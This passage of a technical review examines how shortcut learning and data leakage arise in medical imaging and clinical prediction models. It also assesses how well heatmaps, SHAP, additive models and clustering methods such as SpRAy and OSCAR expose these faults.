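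Oakden-Rayner and colleagues showed how drains affect pneumothorax classifiers in *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging* (2020). Hidden stratification occurs when a model performs well on average but much worse on some subset of patients. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* reports that such gaps can exceed 20% and advises developers to test models on each relevant subset separately. For drains, developers would compare performance on pneumothorax images with and without a drain. This comparison doesn't require a heatmap, but someone must first suspect drains and label them. Testing on data from other hospitals may not reveal the problem, since they also treat pneumothorax with drains.

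A coarse heatmap could easily mislead here. If it highlights the upper chest of a patient with a drain, the model may be responding to the air, the tube or both, even though the viewer expects that region to be highlighted.

### Removing the organ

In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) tested for shortcuts without having to guess what they were. They hid the organ that a doctor would examine and measured whether a network could still make the diagnosis. Their chest X-rays came from PadChest, a large Spanish dataset.

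Networks trained and tested on images with a rectangle containing the lungs blacked out reached AUCs of at least 0.85 for effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the beam reached 0.72 and 0.60. A radiology resident with five years of experience read a sample of the masked images and found two of the 35 cases of disease in images without lungs. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible because the mask had followed the outline of the lungs.

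The result is strong evidence that the images contain diagnostic clues that doctors do not use, but it does not show that networks trained on complete images rely on those clues. Sourget and colleagues found that such networks did better on images without lungs than on images of only the lungs. This suggests that the networks do rely on the clues, but the lungs-only images are largely black and may have been less like the images the networks were trained on.

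The researchers then used SHAP to look for the clues. For enlarged hearts, it highlighted pacemakers as well as the heart itself. People with enlarged hearts may have pacemakers more often, but a pacemaker does not enlarge the heart, so it is a recognisable shortcut. On images without lungs, SHAP highlighted areas near the edge of the film, and the researchers could not find a reason. Masking had already shown that there were clues to find, but the researchers could use SHAP to identify them only where they already knew what the highlighted object was.

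The same test gave a reassuring result for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors recognise partly from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Without the disc, networks performed close to chance, with AUCs of 0.58 and 0.44 depending on the shape of the mask. But networks also responded to the size of the disc, which is not in itself a sign of glaucoma. When the researchers took a network trained on cut-outs of the disc and slightly enlarged the cut-outs for only the patients with glaucoma, its AUC rose to 1.0.

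SHAP highlighted the disc, which is the right place, but could not show whether the network was using the disc's size or its structure. This network may be an extreme case, because the disc's size is much more conspicuous in a cut-out on a black background than in a complete photograph. But neither masking the organ nor checking that the heatmap covers it can expose a shortcut inside the organ.

### MRI scans and the way people prepare them

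Some shortcuts enter when people select or process the images. Wallis and Buvat (2022), in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, studied a public dataset of two-dimensional slices from brain scans. They could classify the tumours with high accuracy without giving the model any information about the tumour itself. They attribute this to radiologists' influence on the choice of slices. A scan contains many slices, and a person who picks one that shows the tumour well also reveals roughly where the tumour is. If one type tends to grow near the base of the brain, for example, a model could identify it from the surrounding anatomy. Wallis and Buvat report that no other paper using the dataset had mentioned the bias.

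Splitting data into training and test sets can create a similar problem. *More slices, less truth*, a 2022 study of heart MRI, examines what happens when slices from one patient end up in both sets. A network can then score well by recognising the patient. Papers that split the data this way typically report accuracy above 95%, while those that keep patients separate report 60–90%. For the images that the network got most wrong, Grad-CAM highlighted structures around the heart and never the heart itself. A viewer would rightly find that suspicious, but to discover the duplicated patients, someone would have to check how the researchers split the data, because the heatmap alone doesn't reveal them.

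More recent work has looked at skull-stripping, a routine step in which software removes everything except the brain from a scan. *An Unexpected Confounder* (2024) found that networks can use the shape of the remaining brain to classify scans from different databases. In *Clever Hans effect in a widely used Alzheimer's disease MRI dataset*, Tinauer and colleagues (2025) used heatmaps to test a hypothesis about such features. They trained the same network on eight versions of the scans, with and without the skull. Some versions reduced the image to black and white, which removes the fine texture of the tissue but keeps its shape. They then compared the networks' accuracy and the similarity of their heatmaps.

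The later version of the study, *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, concludes that skull-stripping steers the network towards brain volume. Networks did better on stripped scans than on complete ones. Calling this a Clever Hans effect is debatable, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain and the paper describes volume as a well-established feature. It criticises the preprocessing for introducing an artificial edge that makes volume easy to read. This is a fault if the aim is to detect subtler changes in the tissue, but it may not be if the aim is only to separate patients from healthy people.

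### Heatmaps and radiologists' outlines

When researchers have no particular shortcut in mind, they often compare a heatmap with a radiologist's outline of the disease. Saporta, Gui and colleagues created a widely used benchmark for this in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). Radiologists outlined the findings on X-rays from Stanford Hospital, and a separate group of radiologists then located the same findings. The heatmaps located them less accurately than the second group did.

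In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) repeated the comparison on 520 of these findings. They counted a hit when the heatmap's maximum, or the point a radiologist had marked, fell inside the outline.

| Source of the location | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| Radiologists | 88.8% |
| Grad-CAM on a convolutional network | 57.5% |
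| Grad-CAM on a vision transformer | 38.1% |

A miss in this table has several possible causes. The model may be using a shortcut elsewhere in the image, or it may have failed to detect the finding at all. The model may also be using the right region while the heatmap highlights the wrong one. Grad-CAM's map has only 10 × 10 cells here, which is too coarse to locate a small lesion precisely. A radiologist also outlines the whole abnormality, but a model may use only part of it or a legitimate sign elsewhere.

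The study contains evidence for both kinds of fault. The convolutional network's hit rate was 54.1% on all 827 outlined findings from Stanford and 68.7% on those it detected, so some of the poor overlap came from the model missing the disease. The vision transformer, a network that processes the image as a set of patches, classified the training hospital's X-rays nearly as well as the convolutional network (average AUC 0.837 against 0.847), but its hit rate was much lower. Its Grad-CAM maps also agreed poorly with its LIME and SHAP maps, which agreed fairly well with each other, so the fault here is more likely in Grad-CAM than in the model.

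A reliance test can show whether the heatmap or the model is at fault for an individual image. Suppose the heatmap highlights a corner and the radiologist outlined the left lung. The overlap score would be the same in either case. If covering the lung lowers the prediction and covering the corner does not, the heatmap was wrong. If the reverse happens, the heatmap was right and the model is faulty because it relies on the corner.

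In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) compared heatmaps with where five radiologists had looked. On one measure, Grad-CAM matched the radiologists' gaze about as well as they matched each other. But radiologists look at many places where they find nothing, so agreement with their gaze is weak evidence that a model has found the disease.

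Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether a plausible heatmap indicates a correct prediction, which is what a doctor at a new hospital would want to know. They measured plausibility by how strongly the attribution concentrates on the chest:

E = (share of the attribution inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest occupies)

E is the share of the attribution that falls in a chest region divided by the share of the image that the region covers. If 90% of the attribution falls in a region that covers 60% of the image, E is 1.5. A uniform heatmap gives 1. The researchers computed E for two models on X-rays from the training hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models reported were false positives, so there were many errors to detect.

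For the convolutional network, the typical E was between 1.55 and 1.67 for correct and incorrect findings alike. At the training hospital, E distinguished the two no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.484, compared with 0.646 for the model's own confidence. In Hanoi, E's AUC rose to 0.618, but an error detector calibrated at the training hospital still did worse there with E than with confidence alone. At the training hospital, higher E had gone with slightly more errors after accounting for confidence, so the detector gave E the wrong sign for Hanoi. Across both models and all the hospitals, adding E to a confidence-based detector never raised its AUC by more than 0.011.

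The mathematics of Grad-CAM explains part of this failure. The convolutional network averages its last layer over all positions and then applies a linear layer. For a network of this kind, let M(u, v) be the map's value at position (u, v) before Grad-CAM discards the negative values. If the map has H × W cells, z is the score for the finding and b is a constant, then

Σ M(u, v) = H × W × (z − b)

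The attribution map divides the model's score among regions of the image, but it provides no independent evidence that the score is correct. A confident false positive also has a high score, and the map usually highlights areas within the chest, as it does for a real finding.

These results concern errors on individual patients, and most such errors may not come from a shortcut. Chapagai and colleagues tested only one summary of the heatmaps and did not ask radiologists to read them. A radiologist might notice a highlighted wire that E does not flag, since a chest drain or pacemaker lies inside the chest, where highlighting counts as plausible.

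## Audits of clinical and tabular prediction models

Many hospital models use tables of patient records rather than images. Each attribution score applies to a named column, such as age or asthma, so an auditor doesn't have to guess what a highlighted image patch contains. The auditor still has to decide whether the model should use that column in that way.

### How to read an additive model

A generalized additive model (GAM) is a glass-box model that learns one curve per feature. To make a prediction, it reads the height of each curve at the patient's value and adds up the heights:

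log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here p is the predicted probability, for example of death, and the left-hand side is its log odds. The constant β₀ sets the baseline. Each curve fⱼ averages zero over the training patients, so a patient's value raises the predicted risk where the curve is positive and lowers it where the curve is negative.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained a generalized additive model to predict death from pneumonia. The model's age curve adds −0.27 to the log odds of death for patients under 50 and +0.35 at age 86. With a baseline risk of 10% (log odds of about −2.2) and all other terms at zero, the predicted risk is about 8% for a patient under 50 and 14% for an 86-year-old. The model also has ten terms for pairs of features, such as age and cancer, which software can draw as coloured grids.

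The curves are the model itself, so they can't misrepresent it the way a heatmap can. If a GAM has no pair terms and its features are independent, the height of a feature's curve is also that feature's SHAP value.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a US project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. A fault first appeared in a less accurate model that learned readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

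The team asked the project's doctors about the rule. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk by Caruana, the doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma often seek care sooner, as Caruana (2017) notes in later slides. Doctors consider those who arrive with pneumonia to be at very high risk and often send them straight to intensive care. This treatment was so effective that patients with asthma died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide on admissions could therefore send home patients with asthma, even though their lower death rate resulted from being admitted.

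Testing the model on new patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the fault, because those patients received the same care. Whether the correlation is spurious depends on the task. In slides for another talk, Caruana (2022) says the unedited model is correct for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. Insurers want to predict what will happen under normal care, but a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know what would happen without that care.

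The project chose logistic regression over the neural networks. The logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could change that weight to zero or a positive number. They knew ways to correct the networks for asthma too, such as retraining them without that column, but they worried that the networks had learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network could learn that pregnancy lowers risk. Caruana and colleagues consider it certain that the networks had learned the asthma pattern. The networks probably had, but Caruana and colleagues don't describe testing whether the predictions relied on asthma, such as by switching that input on and off.

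Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues' GAM found the same pattern in the records of 14,199 patients. Its AUC on the test patients was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, so using a readable model did not reduce accuracy here. The researchers already knew about the asthma pattern, which makes this a known-signal result. The model also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which researchers on the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains these effects too, but leave this for further investigation.

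The heart-rate curve also exposed a problem in the data. It was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and when the researchers checked the records, they found no patients in that range. Hospitals had apparently coded normal heart rates as 0, the value recorded for 91% of patients.

The asthma term is easy to remove, but the model would then treat asthma as irrelevant, and the doctors believe that it makes untreated pneumonia much more dangerous. The correct value can't be estimated from the records, and collecting the data to estimate it would require withholding care. Deleting the column and retraining may also change the curves of correlated features, such as wheezing, which would then absorb part of the effect.

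### Jumps in risk at treatment thresholds

Later audits looked for other traces of treatment. Biological risk usually changes gradually, but doctors often start a treatment when a measurement crosses a round number. *Neural Additive Models* (2020), which uses a small neural network to learn each feature's risk curve, reports jumps in the risk of death at systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225 in intensive-care records. Risk rises just below each threshold and falls just above it, probably because most patients above the threshold receive more aggressive treatment. The same model assigned a lower risk of death to patients with AIDS.

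Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, automated the search for such effects. Their GAM uses decision trees, which can learn sudden steps. For each step in a curve f, they create a second curve f̃ that replaces the step with a straight line between the neighbouring thresholds. They then calculate

T = log P(Y | X, f) − log P(Y | X, f̃)

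where X is the patients' data and Y their outcomes. A large positive T means that the outcomes fit a jump better than a gradual change. A second test looks for places where a curve rises and then falls. It ignores curves that fall and then rise, because many measurements have a healthy range in the middle. The researchers also refit the model on 100 resampled versions of the data to see which details are stable.

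They applied the method to three versions of MIMIC, a public collection of intensive-care records from one US hospital. In all three, the risk of death fell once blood sodium exceeded 150 mEq/L, and patients above 155 had a lower risk than those at 145. In the latest version, the risk associated with creatinine, a marker of kidney trouble, peaked between 3 and 5 mg/dL and then fell sharply.

Lengerich and colleagues then checked the treatment records. Patients received more water and electrolytes around the sodium threshold, and the use of continuous kidney replacement therapy rose sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6. This evidence is stronger than in the asthma case, where the explanation came from doctors' knowledge of usual practice. It still doesn't prove that the treatments caused the drop in risk, since patients above and below a threshold may differ in other ways. Jumps in risk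 at ages 50, 55 and 60 became smoother over the three versions as care changed, while one at 80 remained.

Software now lets doctors edit the curves themselves. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) shows how a doctor can redraw the pneumonia curve so that risk rises gradually between ages 81 and 87. The program displays the effect on accuracy, describes the patients affected and records the reason for the change. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) reports that two physicians on the research team used the program to edit models for sepsis and pneumonia, with plans to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital.

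Users cannot confirm from the accuracy display that such a repair is correct. Raising the predicted risk for asthma would probably make the model less accurate on the old records, because those patients received intensive care. Users therefore have to rely on their own judgement when they make the edit, and even data scientists can misread these curves.

### SHAP summaries and monitoring plots

Many tabular models combine hundreds or thousands of decision trees and have no single curve per feature. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) introduced a fast way to compute exact SHAP values for these models, which makes it practical to explain every prediction in a dataset.

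A SHAP summary plot has a row for each feature, with a dot for each patient in every row. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the patient's measurement was high or low. An auditor can look for features that the model shouldn't use and for effects in the wrong direction. In the pneumonia case, the asthma row would show the dots for patients with asthma on the side that lowers predicted risk.

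A bar chart of average absolute SHAP values can hide a rare but serious fault. Suppose a feature applies to 1% of patients and adds 3 to their log odds. Its SHAP value is 3 × 0.99 = 2.97 for those patients and −0.03 for everyone else, so its average absolute value is only about 0.06. A common feature that shifts every prediction up or down by 0.2 would rank higher. A summary plot draws a dot for each patient, so it shows the rare feature's few extreme values. In one model of deaths in the US population, for example, blood protein had little importance on average but a very large effect for some people.

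For monitoring, Lundberg and colleagues explain the model's error rather than its prediction. They divide the error on each case among the features:

error = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

A negative φⱼ means feature j improved the prediction, and a positive φⱼ means it made the prediction worse. Plotting φⱼ over time can show when the feature stops helping.

They tested this on a model that predicts how long hospital procedures will take, using 147,000 procedures and 2,185 features. They trained it on the first year of data and simulated its use over the next three. Two-thirds of the way through the dataset, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the plot for room 6 changed clearly when the swap began. The researchers knew which plot to inspect, so the test shows that the swap was visible in the plot, not that someone monitoring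 the model would have found it.

The other two problems were real, and the researchers had not known about them. A spike in the plot for general anaesthesia led them to a temporary configuration fault in the electronic records. The plot for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, rose gradually from negative to positive, meaning that the feature reduced the error at first but eventually increased it. The researchers traced this to changes in technology and staffing that had altered how long a common treatment for the disorder took. The model's input was still correct, but its relationship to procedure length had changed.

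These two discoveries are good evidence that monitoring plots can help in the unknown-signal setting, but they don't give a false alarm rate. If each of the 2,185 plots had a 1% chance of a false alarm, every check would produce about 22 of them. Monitoring also has to wait for outcomes, which takes hours for a procedure but could take years for a disease.

Target leakage can look like success on such a plot, because in old records a column that contains the answer reduces the error month after month. The problem becomes apparent only when the model runs on live data, where the column is still empty.

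### When the most important input leaks

Suppose a model has to warn doctors at noon that a patient may be developing sepsis, and the doctors diagnose sepsis at 14:00. A SHAP ranking puts antibiotics and diagnosis codes at the top. This is medically reasonable, but the ranking doesn't show whether that information became available before or after noon.

| Input | When it entered the record | In the record at noon? |
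|---|---|---|
| Sepsis diagnosis code for this stay | After discharge | No |
| Antibiotic order | 15:00 | No |
| Antibiotic order | 11:00 | Yes |
| Diabetes code from an earlier stay | Last year | Yes |

An input leaks if it would not yet be in the record when someone needs the prediction. The code for this stay and the order at 15:00 clearly leak. Whether the order at 11:00 leaks depends on the model's purpose. It is a legitimate input if the hospital wants to estimate how many beds it will need that evening. If the alert is meant to make doctors think of sepsis, they need it before they order antibiotics, so the order comes too late to be a fair input. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* also cites starting antibiotics for sepsis as an example of a subtle leak.

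Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained three models on MIMIC records to predict in-hospital death from diagnosis codes alone. Hospitals use these codes for billing and finalise them only after discharge. The models reached AUCs of 0.971 to 0.976. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, brain death by 113 and palliative care by 98.

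The researchers suspected the codes from the start, so the ranking only illustrated the leak. They didn't train a comparison model on only the codes known at prediction time, so it is unclear how much of the AUC came from leakage. Their literature review suggests that the practice is common. Of 92 studies that used MIMIC to predict an outcome during the same hospital stay, 37 (40%) included the same kind of codes, even though the dataset's documentation warns against it. Some of those codes probably did little harm, since doctors would already have known about chronic conditions such as diabetes.

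An earlier case shows that researchers can publish the evidence of a leak without recognising it. A model for predicting new cases of high blood pressure within a year had an AUC of 0.870. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, pointed out that five of its six most important variables were drugs for high blood pressure. The model's developers had put this ranking in an appendix and discussed other predictors in their article. The model may have been identifying people who already had the condition but no diagnosis in their records. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues asked for the AUC without the drugs, which would measure how much the model depended on them.

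A comparable test involved predicting which COVID-19 patients would enter intensive care. The inputs included mechanical ventilation, which usually begins after admission to intensive care. Removing it lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.64 and precision from 49% to 17%.

### The priest's visit

Deasy, Liò and Ercole (2020), in *Dynamic survival prediction in intensive care units from heterogeneous time series*, trained a neural network on almost everything recorded during the first 48 hours of more than 21,000 intensive-care stays. It predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.85. The researchers ranked the inputs by the weight the network had learned for each type of event. A priest's visit, instructions about resuscitation and a record of consent by the next of kin were all highly indicative of death.

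These events often happen because staff or family think the patient is dying, so the network's predictions may partly reflect what people at the bedside already believe. The visit was recorded before the prediction, so using it isn't target leakage if the aim is only to estimate the chance of death at 48 hours. But it would be a poor input for a system meant to warn doctors of something they had not noticed. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) adds that the predictions could become wrong if visiting patterns changed.

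Deasy and colleagues don't report the network's accuracy without the priest's visit as an input. Removing one of nearly 5,000 event types might have little effect, even if the network relied heavily on signs that people expected the patient to die.

### Leaks that a ranking can miss

The same information often appears in several columns. Suppose leaked information adds 2 to a patient's log odds, and the model spreads that effect equally across ten nearly identical columns. Each column gets a score of 0.2 and could rank below an ordinary feature such as age. Removing one column and retraining would barely change the accuracy, because the other nine carry the same information. The tester has to remove the whole group, and so needs to know which columns belong to it.

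*Self-Powered IIoT Steam-Trap Condition Monitoring Using Thermoelectric Energy Harvesting* (October 2026) describes a classifier for the condition of steam traps, with labels created by engineering rules. The researchers first removed the columns most directly related to those rules, leaving 108. When they removed another 27 columns that were possible proxies, performance dropped substantially. The proxies may have leaked the label or contained real physical information, and the researchers conclude that only independently created labels could show which.

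Other leaks involve features that any doctor would expect to see at the top of an attribution ranking. A previous suicide attempt is a plausible predictor of another, but a hospital may record the same attempt again at later visits. A model can then appear to predict a new attempt when the later code refers to the old one. *Determining Distinct Suicide Attempts From Recurrent Electronic Health Record Codes* proposes using the clinical setting and the time between codes to separate new attempts from repeats.

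Sometimes researchers use the same measurement to make the label and the prediction. *Machine learning for risk stratification of hypertensive disorders of pregnancy* (July 2026) used blood pressure both as an input and to define the outcome, and acknowledges that its high accuracy therefore doesn't show an ability to predict future disease. *Label leakage unmasked*, a June 2026 audit of autism screening models, found a similar problem in public datasets where questionnaire answers determined the label and also served as inputs. The measurements in both cases are available at the time of prediction, so checking timestamps would not reveal the problem. The auditor has to find out how the researchers created the label.

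Leakage from duplicated patients may not show up as a suspicious column. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, an October 2026 review, lists four recurring sources of leakage, including records from the same person in both the training and test data. A model could identify that person from an ordinary combination of age, height and laboratory results, and SHAP would divide the attribution among those columns, as it would for a sound model. A high rank can also raise a false alarm, because the column may be a suppressor.

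### Checking splits and timestamps

Comparing patient ID numbers in the training and test sets finds duplicates directly and takes very little computation. Ramadan and colleagues avoided the problem by excluding test patients who also had admissions in the training set. *Critical Analysis of Data Leakage in WiFi CSI-Based Human Action Recognition* cites Kapoor and Narayanan's list of eight types of leakage. Several of them, such as duplicate records and selecting features using the test data, concern how researchers handled the data, and an attribution ranking is a poor way to look for them.

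Reliable timestamps allow a similarly direct check. A developer can set the prediction time, delete everything stored later and retrain the model. But some datasets, including MIMIC, don't record when staff added or changed a diagnosis code. *Using structured pathology data to predict hospital-wide mortality at admission* recommends using flags that mark a condition as present on admission. Ramadan and colleagues object that staff assign these flags after they assign the codes, so information about a flagged condition may not have been available at admission. They recommend using the time when the system stored each value.

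Attribution may be more useful for faults that pass these checks. The asthma fault would pass, because asthma was in the patient's history on arrival and the fault did not depend on duplicated patients. Another such fault can arise when researchers follow patients with sepsis only until it begins, but follow everyone else until discharge. Time since admission and removal from a ventilator then become signs that a patient doesn't have sepsis, although both are known when the model makes its prediction. A high rank for time since admission could prompt an auditor to ask how the researchers chose the two groups.

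## Searching whole datasets for repeated heatmap patterns

A SHAP summary plot can cover thousands of patients because each column of the data means the same thing for every patient. A pixel's meaning changes from image to image, so people usually inspect image heatmaps one at a time. ImageNet, a standard dataset for training image classifiers, has about 1.2 million training images, and viewing a heatmap for each at five seconds apiece would take about 1,700 hours. A smaller sample may contain few images with the spurious feature, and the viewer has to notice the same odd patch in images that appear dozens apart. Several methods use software to find the recurring patterns, so that a person only has to judge those.

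### How SpRAy groups heatmaps

Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) in their 2019 study of the horse and Pinball models. SpRAy sorts the heatmaps of a class into clusters, each of which may correspond to a different way of recognising the class:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image in the class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, which makes the later steps faster and more robust.
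3. Build a graph in which each heatmap is a node and links join similar heatmaps.
4. Calculate the graph's eigenvalues and use the gaps between them to choose the number of clusters.
5. Look at images from each cluster and decide whether the highlighted feature is a valid reason for the label.

For step 3, Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, describe one common way to weight the link between heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ:

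sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The weight is 1 for identical heatmaps and approaches 0 as they become more different, at a rate set by σ. Step 4 uses the graph's Laplacian matrix,

L = I − D⁻¹S

where S contains all the weights, D has each heatmap's total weight on its diagonal, and I is the identity matrix. If the heatmaps formed three groups with no links between them, exactly three eigenvalues of L would be zero. Weak links between the groups raise some of these values slightly, so a few small eigenvalues followed by a jump suggest how many clusters there are.

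Suppose two heatmaps highlight a corner and two highlight a horse. The similarity weight is 1 within each pair and 0.05 between heatmaps from different pairs, ignoring each heatmap's similarity to itself. The eigenvalues of the normalized graph Laplacian are 0, 0.18, 1.91 and 1.91, and the jump after the second suggests two clusters. The eigenvector for 0.18 is (1, 1, −1, −1), and heatmaps whose entries have the same sign belong together. The jump may be much less obvious with real heatmaps, so someone has to decide how large it must be to indicate separate clusters.

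### Horses and aeroplanes

Lapuschkin and colleagues identified four strategies that the Fisher vector classifier used to recognise horses. It relied on the horse and rider in one cluster, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on the source tag in the last two, one for portrait images and one for landscape images. The tag probably produced two clusters because shrinking the heatmaps to a common shape put it in different places. SpRAy compares where the relevance falls, so one shortcut can produce several clusters, and a shortcut that appears in a different place in every image might not produce any.

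Lapuschkin and colleagues say that SpRAy provided this summary without human interaction, but a person still had to look at the clusters and recognise the tag. They had also known about the tag since 2015, so the horse result only shows that the method works when the spurious signal is already known.

In the aeroplane class, the search revealed a reliance on padding that the researchers had missed when they inspected all 20 classes by hand. The neural network accepts only square images, so software pads the edges of rectangular ones. In aeroplane images, the padding was mostly plain blue background. The eigenvalues for this class had large gaps, and one cluster contained images that the network recognised by their padding. When the researchers changed how the software padded the images, the network's output changed strongly, which confirmed the reliance.

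The padding discovery is some of the best evidence that attribution can reveal a fault in the unknown-signal setting. Unlike the horse tag, the padding wasn't visible in the original photographs. But this discovery is a single success, and it doesn't show how many shortcuts SpRAy missed.

### Searching ImageNet

A person can compare the eigenvalues of 20 classes, but not easily those of 1,000. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, therefore gave each ImageNet class a score for how clearly its heatmaps separate into clusters:

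τ = average of R(C) over several clusterings C

R(C) is high when the clusters are far apart and the heatmaps within each are similar. Inspectors can then start with the highest-scoring classes.

To check the ranking, the researchers inspected 103 classes of an ImageNet network by hand: the 20 with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones. Within the top 20, a higher score predicted a suspected shortcut well. Among the random and lowest-scoring classes, the ranking predicted suspected shortcuts little better than chance, and some of the lowest-scoring classes contained them. The researchers used the class descriptions and their own judgment of the images to decide what counted as a shortcut, so the check measures agreement with their suspicions rather than with tests of whether the network relied on the suspected shortcuts.

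The clusters included watermarked garbage trucks, mannequins wearing stoles, and cartons with one watermark in Chinese characters and another in Latin letters. For laptops, a large cluster contained many nearly identical computer-generated pictures with different designs on the lid.

A person still has to judge which clusters reveal a spurious correlation, as the class "swimming trunks" shows. Anders and colleagues searched for clusters in this class using attributions to an intermediate layer of the network, where the class separated better than it did in the pixels. The two most distinct clusters contained good pictures of swimming trunks. The third contained bare male torsos, which often appear with swimming trunks but aren't part of them.

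Anders and colleagues also measured misses by training ten networks on handwritten digits, each with 20% of the training examples of one digit coloured. They then coloured every test image to see how often the network answered with that digit. Most networks that had learned the shortcut got a high score, but the network for the digit 8 scored close to 0 even though it often mistook coloured digits for 8s. The network for the digit 1 got a high score although the colour confused it comparatively little.

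In 2023, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all of ImageNet in a different way. They looked for harmful spurious features, which are enough to trigger a class even when the object is absent. They split the network's score for class k into parts:

fₖ(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + constant

The parts come from principal component analysis, which finds the main ways the images of a class differ in the network's last layer. For hummingbirds, one component responds to bird feeders, which are visible in 15% of the training images.

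Software selected ten components per class. For each component, a machine-learning researcher looked at the five training images in which it was strongest, an artificial image generated to strengthen it, and Grad-CAM heatmaps. The researcher marked a component as spurious only if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class, the five training images consistently contained it, and the heatmaps mostly highlighted areas away from the class object. The review took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the 337 marked components, 322 remained, in 230 classes.

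The heatmap was only one of the three criteria, so the study can't show how many features the labeller would have found with heatmaps alone. An earlier search, Salient ImageNet, relied mainly on highlighted areas outside the object. It reported 630 spurious features in 357 classes but missed the hummingbird's feeder. It also used a different network and weaker criteria, so the larger number doesn't mean it found more harmful features.

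Neuhaus and colleagues confirmed examples with real photographs instead of edited ones. Four classifiers labelled photographs of feeders with no birds as "hummingbird", including some with bees on the feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. Graffiti triggered "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves triggered "koala". The researchers then collected 75 such photographs for each of 100 features. This collection shows that many models share these faults. It can't be used to estimate how often the faults occur in practice, because the researchers kept only photographs that at least two of the four classifiers got wrong.

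### Comparing three networks with OSCAR

A person can recognise a watermark or a bird feeder, but may not see what a network uses to tell men's chest X-rays from women's. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, try to avoid this problem with a method called OSCAR. It compares three networks:

- the network under audit, which predicts the label
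- a baseline network, which predicts the same label but learns from data balanced by the suspected attribute, such as sex
- an attribute network, which predicts the suspected attribute itself

OSCAR divides every heatmap into the same regions and ranks them by average attribution. Each region's median rank over all test images then gives one ranking per network. If the audited network relies on the attribute, its ranking should resemble that of the attribute network in ways that the baseline doesn't explain. OSCAR measures this with a partial correlation. If r is the ordinary correlation between two rankings, and A, T and B stand for the audited, attribute and baseline networks, then

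ρ = (r_AT − r_AB × r_TB) / √((1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_TB²))

For example, correlations of r_AT = 0.8, r_AB = 0.6 and r_TB = 0.5 give ρ = 0.5/0.69, or about 0.72.

The software uses a permutation test to estimate whether such a value could arise by chance. It shuffles the regions 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled rankings give a correlation at least as strong. The p-values are probably too small, because shuffling treats the regions as independent, but neighbouring regions of a Grad-CAM heatmap usually get similar scores.

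Achara and colleagues deliberately trained biased networks on three datasets. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the label was blond hair, which was linked to gender. Of 10,000 training images, only 25 showed blond men and 25 showed women who weren't blond. In the second dataset, of chest X-rays, sex was linked to fluid around the lungs, with equally few exceptions. In the third, of brain scans, sex was linked to Alzheimer's disease.

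| Data | Network | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Portraits | ResNet50 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Portraits | InceptionV3 | 0.85–0.86 |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet50 | 0.90–0.92 |
| Chest X-rays | InceptionV3 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Brain scans | ResNet50 | 0.89 |

The correlations fell when the researchers added more exceptions to the training data. When exceptions made up 40% of the data, the correlations were negative for portraits and near zero for X-rays. This is evidence that OSCAR responds to reliance on the attribute rather than to the mere presence of information about it. A simple classifier could read gender almost equally well from the internal features of the biased portrait network (AUC 0.982) and the balanced one (0.972).

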